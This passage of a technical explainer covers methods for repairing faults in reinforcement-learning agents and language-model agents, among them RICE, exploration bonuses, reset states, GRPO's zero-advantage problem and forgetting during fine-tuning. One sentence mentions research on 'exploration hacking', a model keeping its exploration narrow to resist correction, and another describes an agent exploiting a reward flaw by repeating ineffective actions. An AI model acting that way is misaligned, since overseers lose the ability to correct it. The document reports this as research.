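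RND uses two networks. The target network f has random parameters that never change, and it turns each state into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers for the states that the agent visits. It becomes accurate on familiar states and usually remains inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. RICE adds the squared error to the task reward:

R′(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + λ‖f(s_{t+1}) − f̂(s_{t+1})‖²

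The number λ sets the size of the bonus. When the cart first edges around a pallet, the predictor has never trained on the states beside the pallet, so its error is high and so is the bonus. After many visits, both shrink and the task reward dominates again. The bonus rewards the cart for trying the manoeuvre before it has completed a delivery that way.

Random network distillation (RND) gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, whether it crashes or gets through. The task reward still has to distinguish between these outcomes, so the bonus cannot correct a task reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

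In most of RICE's experiments, every positive λ tested improved performance, and the exact value made little difference. For the file-modifying agent, the bonus raised evasion from 58.4 to 68.2 per cent. However, that comparison has only one result per setting. In the main experiments on the same task, the standard deviation was 7 to 9 percentage points, so chance could account for much of the difference.

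### How RICE compares with other repairs

Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on four robot-control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and on four applications: a cryptocurrency-mining strategy, computer-network defence, simulated driving, and the file-modification task.

They compared it with ordinary PPO fine-tuning, StateMask-R, and Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning (JSRL). In JSRL, an existing policy plays the start of an episode and then hands over to a policy that is still learning. A curriculum gradually changes the handover point. The researchers made JSRL a repair method by initialising the learning policy as a copy of the existing one. They also ran RICE with reset states picked at random from the agent's episodes. Higher scores are better throughout the table, even when they are negative.

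| Task | Before | PPO | JSRL | StateMask-R | RICE with random resets | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,635 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,964 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.23 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,128 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
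| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −23.0 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| File modification | 42.2% | 49.3% | 43.1% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |

RICE had the highest average on every task, but its advantage varied widely. Ordinary PPO fine-tuning achieved 76 to 95 per cent of RICE's improvement on the four MuJoCo tasks, which are simple control tasks, but only 2 to 47 per cent on the applications. Longer training was therefore enough for most of the gain on the MuJoCo tasks, while the applications benefited much more from RICE's changes.

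The choice of reset state also mattered. With random resets, RICE scored below ordinary PPO fine-tuning on five of the eight tasks, although some of the differences were tiny. In network defence, random resets left the agent worse than before. StateMask-R made both the network-defence and driving agents worse.

These results measure overall return, not how often a particular fault occurs. A higher driving score suggests fewer crashes and better progress, but does not show that the car has stopped making a specific mistake.

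RICE also helped the researchers find a fault in the file-modification task's reward. The reward compared the detector's current score with its score at the start of the episode, so the agent could earn the same reward again by repeating an action that no longer had any effect. After the researchers made the reward depend on the latest change and increased the intermediate rewards, a newly trained agent succeeded 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for the RICE repair under the old reward.

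### What the theory assumes

Cheng and colleagues give a theoretical argument for mixed starts. Their proof limits how far the repaired policy can fall short of a perfect one:

V*(ρ) − V′(ρ) ≤ [ε / (1 − γ)²] · max_s [d*(s) / μ(s)]

V*(ρ) and V′(ρ) are the expected returns of the perfect and repaired policies from the usual starts. ε is an upper bound on the improvement still available from changing a single action, averaged over the states that the repaired policy visits when episodes start from μ. The final ratio is how often a perfect policy visits a state divided by how often training starts there. If a perfect policy spends 1 per cent of its time in a state and 0.01 per cent of training episodes start there, the ratio is 100.

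The limit is loose even in favourable cases, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the term 1/(1 − γ)² equals 10,000. If the perfect policy visits a state that μ leaves out, the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no useful limit.

RICE gets its critical states from the old policy, so its theory assumes that the old policy already reaches every state a perfect policy would visit. The warehouse cart violates this assumption. A perfect cart passes through the space beside the pallet, but the old cart crashes before getting there. If the old cart braked and went around the pallet once in 100 encounters, it would visit the states beside the pallet about one hundredth as often as a perfect cart, and the assumption would hold for them.

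The argument that critical states are better than random ones also assumes that a policy with a higher return covers the perfect policy's states at least as well. Cheng and colleagues check this in a model with only two states, and it is not true in general. A cart that always takes the long detour may get a higher return than one that keeps trying the narrow gap and usually crashes, yet only the cart that tries the gap ever reaches the states on the other side. The proof also compares upper limits on the shortfall, so the actual shortfall may not be smaller. It does not include the benefit of the exploration bonus.

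The researchers tested RICE on the mountain car task, where the car has to build up speed by driving back and forth. This case breaks the coverage assumption because their agent rarely left the area around the start, even after a million training steps. The mask network had no useful states to select, so RICE was essentially reduced to RND.

A developer can sometimes avoid this limitation, because the inequality depends on where training starts and not on how the agent got there. If the simulator allows it, the developer can place the cart beside the pallet even though the old policy never took it there. With physical equipment, someone or something has to bring the machine to that state. Cheng and colleagues suggest training an agent to reach a critical state through a series of intermediate goals.

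### Taking over from another agent

An agent's own episodes may cover only a small part of the situations it should handle. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measure this by handing control of a simulated robot from one agent to another mid-run. They trained 160 agents with four algorithms in each of four MuJoCo environments. For each agent, they generated 200 trajectories, kept the 100 with the highest returns, and took five states from each. The agent taking over failed if the robot fell or the simulator otherwise ended the episode within a set number of steps after the handover.

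In the Humanoid task, a two-legged robot has to run without falling. PPO agents failed in 3.9 per cent of cases when they continued from their own states, but in 81.6 per cent when they took over from other PPO agents. Agents trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which rewards variety in the agent's actions, failed in 0.9 per cent of cases from their own states and 38.0 per cent after a handover. The previous agent could almost always continue from the handover states, so the robot's position was recoverable. In Ant, where a four-legged robot is harder to tip over, failure rates after a handover were at most 10 per cent.

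The agents had learned different postures. One might lean in a particular direction as it ran, and another that took over from it would lose its balance while shifting to its own posture. Their states hardly overlapped, even when they were trained with the same algorithm. These tests are harsher than ordinary use if agents never take over from each other, but they show how little of the environment a successful agent may have mastered.

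Lan and colleagues then started about 90 per cent of a new SAC agent's training episodes from states produced by other agents. The number of other agents made a large difference. In Humanoid, failures after taking over from unfamiliar SAC agents changed as follows:

| Source of reset states | Failure rate after a handover |
|---|---|
| No resets | 38.0% |
| 1 other agent | 55.7% |
| 2 other agents | 41.5% |
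| 4 other agents | 24.0% |
| 8 other agents | 11.4% |
| 16 other agents | 13.2% |
| The agent's own earlier states | 5.8% |

Resetting to the states of just one other agent made the problem worse, probably because the new agent overfitted to those states. Using states from more agents helped, up to about eight agents.

The last row shows the paper's method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation. It stores states that led to high rewards over the next 50 steps, then takes five candidates and starts from the one to which the agent currently assigns the lowest value. The agent handled these states well earlier in training but may have become worse at them since. Choosing a stored state at random gave a failure rate of 19.7 per cent, so the selection accounted for much of the improvement. The agent's ordinary performance did not suffer. Using 16 other agents worked better in the simpler Walker2d and Hopper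 tasks, but training them meant that the whole process took about 16 times as much computation.

Lan and colleagues used these resets throughout training, so their results do not show how well the method would repair a finished agent. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) also studies exploration during the main training, with a test that makes exploration's contribution easier to isolate.

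Their agent moves through a grid of 5 by 5 squares. During training it starts in one corner and has to reach another along the same edge. During testing it starts in a corner on the opposite edge. One version occasionally takes random actions. The other chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, and c controls the bonus. Both learn the best route from the training start. From the new start, the version with the bonus reliably takes the best route, while the other does worse and varies much more between runs.

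The agents store a separate value for each square and action, so they cannot transfer knowledge between similar squares as a neural network might. The bonus helped because the agent had already visited and learned about the squares it needed in the test. This is a plausible reason to explore during a repair, since a slip or an unusual start may take the agent to those squares.

In larger games, Jiang and colleagues rewarded agents for exploring where more experience could reduce their uncertainty. They trained several predictors and gave a larger bonus where the predictors disagreed. In Crafter, a survival game with a new world in each episode, changing only the exploration method raised the score from 4.3 to 11.7 per cent. On Procgen, a collection of games with varying levels, their method achieved almost three times the median score of the earlier method it built on. Agents whose bonuses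 also rewarded unavoidable randomness did worse than a standard agent with no bonus. Jiang and colleagues also cite evidence that RND may suit games with rare rewards better than games in general, so it may not be the best choice for every repair even if it worked in one.

### Practising where a robot fails

Resets are harder with robots because a robot cannot jump back to an earlier state. In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) do the repetitive practice in a simulation that closely matches the real robot's workspace. They call this approach failure-boundary learning, where the boundary is the point in an attempt at which the robot can probably no longer recover.

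They apply it to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. These models had learned by copying demonstrations, so the experiments test reinforcement learning that follows imitation learning. For each task, the researchers first trained the model on 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. The model then practised in 128 simulations at once, with some randomness in its actions.

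The simulator records where each attempt breaks down. When the robot moves a block onto a coaster, for instance, the phases are reaching, grasping, carrying and placing, with weights of 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.45. Suppose the robot fails halfway through placing the block. Its total credit is

0.10 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.775.

The completed phases receive a reward r of 0.775, and placing receives 0. The method converts these rewards to training labels using y = 2r − 1, which gives +0.55 for the completed phases and −1 for placing. Training reinforces movements with positive labels and discourages those with negative ones. If the robot drops the block halfway through carrying, even the successful reach and grasp receive a reward of only 0.45 and therefore a label of −0.1. The method thus reinforces the early parts of a failed attempt only when the robot gets far enough through the task.

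Throughout this practice, an extra loss keeps the model close to the real demonstrations. Removing it lowered success by 10 to 13 per cent.

The researchers tested the models on a real robot that placed blocks, swept a cube into a dustpan and inserted a plug. Each average below covers 90 attempts with the stronger of their two models, π₀.₅. The new conditions changed the lighting, the background and the objects' positions. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each attempt relative to others in its group.

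| Training | Success in familiar conditions | Success in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations | 67.8% | 52.2% |
| 100 real demonstrations | 78.9% | 54.4% |
| 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations | 56.7% | 41.1% |
| The same, followed by GRPO | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| The same, followed by PPO | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| The same, followed by failure-boundary learning | 84.4% | 72.2% |

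Practice in simulation clearly helped, and it improved performance in new conditions more than another 50 real demonstrations did. Failure-boundary learning's advantage over PPO is less certain. In new conditions, it succeeded in 65 of 90 attempts (72.2 per cent), and PPO succeeded in 61 (67.8 per cent). Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 62.2 to 80.4 and 57.6 to 76.5, overlap substantially. When the researchers gave PPO the same information about progress, its success rate rose to 70.0 per cent.

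As with RICE, the starting policy had to be reasonably competent. In the plug task, the robot almost never succeeded when it practised in simulation without the initial demonstrations. Its success rate in new conditions was 46.7 per cent when it started from real demonstrations alone, 60.0 per cent from simulated demonstrations alone, and 70.0 per cent from both. The method also needs an accurate simulation and a hand-written definition of each phase, which Chen and colleagues estimate takes about two hours for a new task.

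They also checked where the improvement occurred. They repeatedly reset the simulator to points in 192 failed attempts and measured how often the robot could still succeed from each one. They placed the boundary where this success rate fell below 50 per cent. The method's labels identified the correct phase in 78.1 per cent of the attempts, compared with 52.1 per cent for always guessing the most common phase. After training, the boundary came 31 steps later. The chance of recovery rose by 21.3 percentage points near the boundary but by only 3.8 points well beyond it, although the robot had much more room to improve there.

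## When does exploration fail to reach the fault?

An agent can learn from exploration only when some of its attempts go better than others. The robot in the plug task almost never succeeded in simulation without demonstrations, so practice alone gave it few successes to reinforce. Language-model agents often have the same problem because their reward is commonly a single pass or fail at the end of a long task. Many developers also train them with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task.

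### When every attempt earns the same reward

GRPO samples a group of attempts at one task from the current policy and gives each attempt i an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes every token, or piece of text, in that attempt more likely. A negative one makes every token less likely.

Suppose a language model steers the warehouse cart and makes eight attempts to get past the fallen pallet, earning 1 for a delivery and 0 for a crash. If two attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each crash gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all eight crash, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set all the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains.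 A harsher penalty for crashing would leave them at zero, because the mean would fall by as much as each reward. The advantages are also zero if all eight attempts succeed.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both outcomes is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If a cart gets past the pallet once in 100 attempts, only 7.7 per cent of groups of eight attempts will include both successes and failures, even if every episode starts in front of the pallet. At one success in 100,000 attempts, about one group in 12,500 will include both.

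*ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that the agent learns nothing from the other groups. GRPO multiplies each advantage by a ratio of new to old probabilities, so when the advantages are zero, the reward part of the objective is zero whatever the parameters are. Only the KL penalty remains, if the developer uses one, and it discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy. If the reference policy is the agent before the repair, the penalty holds the agent to its old behaviour. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports this effect on 190 maths problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

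*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists common responses, including resampling such groups and predicting which tasks will produce them so that training can skip those tasks. Skipping a task saves computation, but if the agent never succeeds at that task, skipping it also removes the fault from training.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether other algorithms get past the barrier. They gave a small language model a list of connections in a star-shaped network and asked for the path from the centre to a named end point. They trained it with a variant of GRPO and with three methods meant for harder problems, two that score the intermediate steps and one that encourages varied answers. On a network with 10 branches of 10 nodes each, the model never found the path in training with any of the four. All four worked on a network with three branches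 of three nodes, which the model already solved about 20 per cent of the time.

VinePPO, one of the step-scoring methods, continues an attempt several times from the points before and after a step, and rewards the step if the success rate rises. When no continuation succeeds, both rates are zero, so the step earns no reward. The other method can use a second model to make the continuations. When the researchers supplied one that already solved about 85 per cent of the hard networks, about 60 per cent of steps received a non-zero score. The model in training still solved nothing, and often drifted into repeating characters or words.

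When half the training tasks were easier ones with 5 branches of 5 nodes, the model eventually learned the hard tasks too, with the algorithm unchanged. Two other easy versions failed. With 2 branches of 5 nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. With 5 branches of 2 nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list. Both habits earn full reward on the easy tasks but fail on the hard ones, so a developer who builds easier tasks to repair a fault has to choose ones that need the same skill as the hard tasks.

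### Starting from an expert's failed attempt

Starting from reset states can also make success more likely. Suppose a task needs five correct steps and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right. A full attempt succeeds once in 100,000 times, but an attempt that starts with three steps already done succeeds once in 100. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures then rises from 1 in 12,500 to about 1 in 13.

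*Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) takes such states from a stronger model's attempts, including failed ones. One of its environments is WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. An 8-billion-parameter model first imitated GPT-4's successful attempts, then repeatedly made its own attempts and trained on those that succeeded. GPT-4 had solved only about 35 per cent of the training tasks, and roughly half of the rest remained unsolved after these further rounds. The small model often bought something unsuitable from the first page of results. GPT-4 had sometimes correctly gone on to the next page, then failed for another reason.

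Their method separates the useful actions in a failed attempt from the harmful ones:

1. Take five evenly spaced states from the expert's attempt and let the agent continue from each.
2. If the agent fails from the usual start but succeeds from a later state, treat the expert's actions up to that state as a way to begin.
3. If the agent succeeds from one state but fails from the next, assume that the expert made a mistake between them. If the agent succeeds again from a later state, treat the expert's actions after the mistake as a recovery.
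4. Fine-tune the agent on these actions and its own successful continuation. When teaching a recovery, leave out everything before the state that needs it.

The strongest comparison method made six attempts per task in each round, all from the usual start, and completed 53.6 per cent of WebShop tasks. The new method completed 58.4 per cent with the same number of attempts. In ScienceWorld, where tasks take about 20 steps, the new method completed 68.5 per cent and the comparison method 62.5 per cent. Adding GPT-3.5's attempts raised the new method's WebShop figure to 62.0 per cent, even though GPT-3.5 itself completed only 23.2 per cent. However, the extra starting points also raised the number of attempts from six to 11.

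A smaller experiment shows how much the starting point matters. After one round of training, 11 attempts per task from the usual start left the win rate below 40 per cent. Two attempts per task, one from the usual start and one from an expert's state, raised it to 40 per cent.

The reward in this method only selects which sequences the agent imitates, so the results do not show how GRPO would perform from the same states. The method also requires the developer to restore the environment to any chosen point, which is easy in a simulated shop but usually impossible on a live website.

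### Failures that persist while the score rises

An agent may answer a question correctly by one route and still fail whenever it enters a particular state. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) looked for such states in language models that answer maths, science and general-knowledge questions. They searched the attempts from a GRPO run for phrases of three to six tokens, kept those that occurred often enough, and ranked them by how many of the attempts containing them ended correctly. The lowest-ranked phrases mark states from which the model rarely recovers, though the phrases need not cause the failures.

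In OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the failure phrases from grade-school maths problems were mostly signs of self-correction. Only 5.6 per cent of attempts containing "Let's recheck" succeeded. Late in training, about 7 per cent of attempts contained phrases from a larger set of failure phrases, and 24 per cent of those attempts succeeded, compared with 44 per cent of the others. In the stronger Qwen3-4B, the phrases referred to operations the model could not carry out. None of the 56 attempts containing "the inverse of A" succeeded.

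Reinforcement learning hardly changed how often OLMo2-1B entered the marked states. Over 210 training steps, its accuracy rose from 0.2 to 47 per cent, while the share of attempts entering a marked state stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Its success rate from those states rose only as fast as its overall success rate.

Zero advantages cannot fully explain this. On 46 per cent of the questions where an attempt entered a marked state, another of the five attempts was correct, so the rewards in those groups usually differed. However, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it does not single out the step where the attempt went wrong. A correct attempt that took another route also does not show how to recover from the marked state.

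Wang and Chen supply examples before the reinforcement learning begins. They search a large collection of pretraining text, the general text a language model first learns from, for exact matches of the failure phrases. They extract about 2,000 tokens around each match, which gives them 35 million tokens. They then return to the base model, which has not yet had reinforcement learning, continue its pretraining on this text, and run the same reinforcement learning again. They put a control model through the same process with text retrieved using neutral phrases such as "step 1".

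This is closer to partial retraining than to fine-tuning the finished agent. It keeps only the list of phrases from the first reinforcement-learning run, and the developer has to test the new agent's other abilities again.

The targeted text beat the neutral text in 10 of 11 cases across the maths and mixed-question settings. Nine of those 10 cases used 35 million tokens and one used 100 million. The table shows six of the 35-million-token comparisons, giving the percentage of answers that were correct after reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on text selected for its quality and reasoning content.

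| Model and questions | When the text was added | No extra text | Neutral text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, maths | Before mid-training | 37.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2-1B, mixed | Before mid-training | 43.2 | 45.3 | 45.8 |
| OLMo2-1B, maths | After mid-training | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| OLMo2-1B, mixed | After mid-training | 52.6 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, maths | To the released base model | 74.5 | 73.0 | 75.4 |
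| Qwen3-4B, mixed | To the released base model | 72.9 | 72.1 | 74.0 |

The repair's results are less favourable when compared with using no extra text, and in the fourth row it scored 1.1 points lower. Scores vary by about one point between repeated runs. The first row's 2.0-point lead over neutral text is about twice that variation, but its 0.8-point lead over no extra text is within it. Most of the other comparisons come from single runs. A larger collection of text did not help and could do serious harm. Before any reinforcement learning, 35 million targeted tokens raised Qwen3-4B's average on eight benchmarks from 37.5 to 40.5, whereas a billion lowered it to 18.8.

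It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the marked states. After the repair, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 49.9 per cent of attempts containing "the inverse of A", which suggests it had learned a missing calculation. But in a wider check on maths and science questions, success stayed low for operation phrases taken from a model's own failures. OLMo2-1B wrote "Let's recheck" almost four times as often as before, but its success rate after the phrase rose only from 5.6 to 6.3 per cent. Neutral text raised OLMo2-1B's success from the marked states about as much as targeted text did.

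### Exploration that narrows during training

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of attempts that further learning depends on. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tracked Pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, and Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. When Pass@8 falls, more groups of eight attempts contain no success to reinforce.

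Chen and colleagues trained models with PPO on puzzles including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct became more likely to succeed on a single attempt in both. But its Pass@8, the share of puzzles solved at least once in eight attempts, fell from 47.3 to 34.0 per cent in Sokoban and from 49.2 to 30.7 per cent in FrozenLake. Further attempts added little after training because the agent mostly succeeded on the same puzzles each time. Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse. In simulated shopping and household tasks, which resemble the text that language models learn from, both single-attempt success and Pass@8 rose.

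The effect varies even among unfamiliar games. In FrozenLake, Pass@8 ended below its starting value for all four models, but in Sokoban it rose for two of them.

The researchers attribute the collapse to states that the model does not understand. The model receives each Sokoban board as rows of symbols. Its perplexity on these rows, roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing among at each prediction, was 164, although each square has only seven possible contents. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets reduced the perplexity to about 20.

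Their remedy, called SPA, teaches the model how the environment works before rewarding it for success. The model plays the game and, before each action, writes a description of the current state and its prediction of the next state. The researchers replace both with the true states from the simulator and fine-tune the model on the corrected records. They then start PPO from this model. The results below are percentages for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

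| Training | Sokoban Pass@1 | Sokoban Pass@8 | FrozenLake Pass@1 | FrozenLake Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.3 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary PPO | 25.6 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 30.7 |
| PPO with coordinates added | 52.7 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 34.8 |
| Coordinates, with a reward for predictions during training | 44.5 | 50.0 | 37.7 | 43.0 |
| SPA | 59.8 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 75.0 |

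In Sokoban, the coordinates alone account for most of the improvement in Pass@1. In FrozenLake, the model gained far more from learning to predict the next state.

The predictions had to be correct. When the researchers left the model's own mistaken descriptions in the fine-tuning data, Pass@1 in Sokoban reached only 39.2 per cent. When they replaced the model's moves with random ones, it reached 20.2 per cent, lower than with ordinary PPO. SPA's agents visited fewer states in total than ordinary agents, but more of the states that lead to success.

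SPA needs a simulator that reveals the true state, and each figure comes from a single run. The knowledge did not carry over between games. An agent trained on Sokoban solved 15.9 per cent of FrozenLake puzzles, compared with 17.2 per cent for the untrained model. Because SPA's fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning, the experiments do not show whether it would restore variety in an agent whose exploration has already collapsed.

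Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) raise the further possibility in *Exploration Hacking* that a model could in principle resist a correction by keeping its own exploration narrow.

### Discouraging repetition

Simply telling an agent to explore more can make it perform worse. Hua, Yue and Ren (*Learning to Explore*, 2026) instructed agents that operate Android phone apps to try alternative actions whenever a state was unfamiliar. They tested models of three sizes, each trained in four ways. Scores fell in 8 of the 12 cases, by as much as 4.9 points. Hua and colleagues argue that the agents gathered information of little value and made poor use of what they found.

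In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent may repeat an impossible action and receive the same error message until it runs out of steps. To discourage this, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, keep a list of the observations in the current episode. They subtract 1/40 of the reward for success whenever a new observation exactly matches an earlier one.

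Penalizing repeated observations means that failed attempts no longer all earn the same reward. If success is worth 1, an agent that fails after 30 repeated observations scores −0.75, and one that fails after 10 scores −0.25. Dupty and colleagues used PPO, but in GRPO this difference would produce non-zero advantages even in a group with no successes. Unlike a novelty bonus, the penalty does not reward the agent for reaching new but irrelevant states. However, it cannot show the agent how to finish the task, so it helps most when an agent that stops repeating itself has a reasonable chance of finding the solution.

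The researchers trained two agents for 100 steps with identical settings except for the penalty. They tested both agents on the same 256 episodes, 128 in familiar rooms and 128 in new ones.

| Measure | Familiar rooms, no penalty | Familiar rooms, penalty | New rooms, no penalty | New rooms, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an observation | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different locations visited per episode | 4.68 | 6.17 | 4.87 | 6.88 |
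| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Impossible actions after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 | 10.12 | 5.09 |

During training, the penalised agent began to cover more of the environment before its success rate pulled ahead at about 50 steps. This order is consistent with wider exploration leading to the improvement.

After 300 training steps, the penalised agent completed 94.5 per cent of tasks in new rooms, compared with 82.8 per cent for an agent trained with GiGPO, a method related to GRPO. The penalty reduced repetition less in WebShop, where 40.8 per cent of the penalised agent's steps were repetitive, compared with 43.3 per cent of the GiGPO agent's. All these experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Exact matching suits ALFWorld because its messages follow fixed templates, but it would miss repetition in an environment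 that describes the same state in different words.

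## What does a repair damage elsewhere?

A repair changes parameters that the agent also uses in other situations, so it can cause forgetting, the loss of an existing ability. If every repair episode starts with the warehouse cart in front of a fallen pallet, no episode reaches the packing desk until the cart learns to get round the pallet. Until then, training cannot correct any damage to the cart's ability to line up with the desk.

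### How practice in one place spoils another

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task's states into two groups. The agent visits CLOSE states often from the start of fine-tuning. It reaches FAR states only through CLOSE ones, so it rarely sees them until it has learned to handle the CLOSE ones. An agent that already behaves well in FAR states can lose that ability while practising in CLOSE states, and then has to relearn it.

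One of their demonstrations uses a policy with only two parameters. An agent walks along a line from its home to an apple, then back. It gains 1 for each step in the right direction and loses 1 for each step in the wrong one. It observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and it steps right with probability

σ(w·o + b),

where σ converts any number into a probability and w and b are the parameters. The researchers first train the agent on the return trip, where it should always step left, and then on the whole task.

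A gradient update of size η that makes a step to the right more likely on the way out changes w by −ηc and b by +η. This raises w·o + b by η(1 + c²) on the way out, but also changes it by η(1 − c²) on the way back. With c = 0.5, these changes are 1.25η and 0.75η, so 60 per cent of each correction carries over to the return trip, where it is wrong. With c = 1, nothing carries over. Consistent with this, forgetting in the experiments was worse for small c, when the two trips look alike to the agent. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent took longer to reach the return trip and practise it.

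Wołczyk and colleagues describe two situations that lead to this kind of forgetting. In one, the state coverage gap, the agent performs well in FAR states but has never learned to handle CLOSE ones. A robot might be able to pick up an object but not open the drawer that contains it. The cart has the same problem when its episodes start at the pallet, because it can't yet get past an obstacle to reach the familiar route.

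In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of a good one. It is fairly competent everywhere, but its small errors add up, so it seldom reaches the FAR states. If getting there takes 100 correct steps and the copy gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it arrives in 13 per cent of episodes. Fine-tuning then corrects the early steps but makes the later ones worse.

### Holding the network to its earlier behaviour

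A retention method adds a second loss to the reinforcement-learning loss to preserve what the agent could already do. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parameters:

L_EWC(θ) = Σ_i F_i · (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

Here θ_old are the parameters before fine-tuning, and F_i measures how strongly the old policy's action probabilities depend on parameter i:

F_i = E[(∂ log π_old(a|s) / ∂θ_i)²]

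Parameters with a large F_i are expensive to move, while the others can change more freely.

Behavioural cloning (BC) penalises changes in behaviour instead. Before fine-tuning, the developer stores a set B of states that the old policy handles well. The loss is

L_BC(θ) = E[KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s))], averaged over states s in B.

The KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as their probabilities become more different. If the old cart turned left at a corner 90 per cent of the time and the new one turns left half the time, the divergence is 0.37. If the new one turns left only 10 per cent of the time, it is 1.76.

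Kickstarting (KS) uses the same divergence but measures it in the states that the agent is visiting now:

L_KS(θ) = E[KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s))], averaged over states s that π_θ visits.

Kickstarting needs no stored states, but it protects only behaviour that the agent is currently using. It also assumes that the old policy is worth copying in the states the agent visits. This is true in an imperfect cloning gap, where the old policy is decent everywhere. In a state coverage gap, the old policy has never learned how to act in the CLOSE states, so kickstarting makes the agent copy meaningless actions in the states where it needs to learn.

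A repair usually resembles the second case. Kickstarting would pull the cart back towards driving into the pallet. Behavioural cloning on states from ordinary deliveries would protect the cart's cornering and let its behaviour at the pallet change, provided the developer keeps pallet states out of the stored data.

Algorithms that learn from stored experience can also keep old experience in their training data. Wołczyk and colleagues call this episodic memory, and note that on-policy algorithms such as PPO can't easily use it. Another way to avoid forgetting is to freeze the old policy and train a separate correction.

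### What retention achieved in games and robotics

Wołczyk and colleagues tested these methods on NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. Their starting policy was a 33-million-parameter network trained to copy AutoAscend, a hand-written program, from 115 billion steps of play. This policy scored 5,218 points but rarely left the first level, so the deeper levels were its FAR states. They fine-tuned it with a version of PPO and tested each result in 1,000 games per run.

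| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with BC | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with KS | 10,588 | 2.66 |

The agent lost almost nine-tenths of its score with plain fine-tuning, and even with EWC it scored lower than before. With kickstarting, its score doubled. The researchers gradually reduced the kickstarting loss, which let the agent move away from the old policy as it improved. They also switched off PPO's usual bonus for random actions whenever they used a retention method, so that bonus may have contributed to the drop in score with plain fine-tuning.

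As its formula suggests, kickstarting didn't protect skills needed in states the agent wasn't reaching. The dungeon has a deep puzzle level based on Sokoban, and solving it earns useful equipment but no immediate points. The fine-tuned agent didn't reach this level early in training, so its skill at the puzzle declined. Behavioural cloning used AutoAscend's recorded games, which kept the agent practising the puzzle throughout training.

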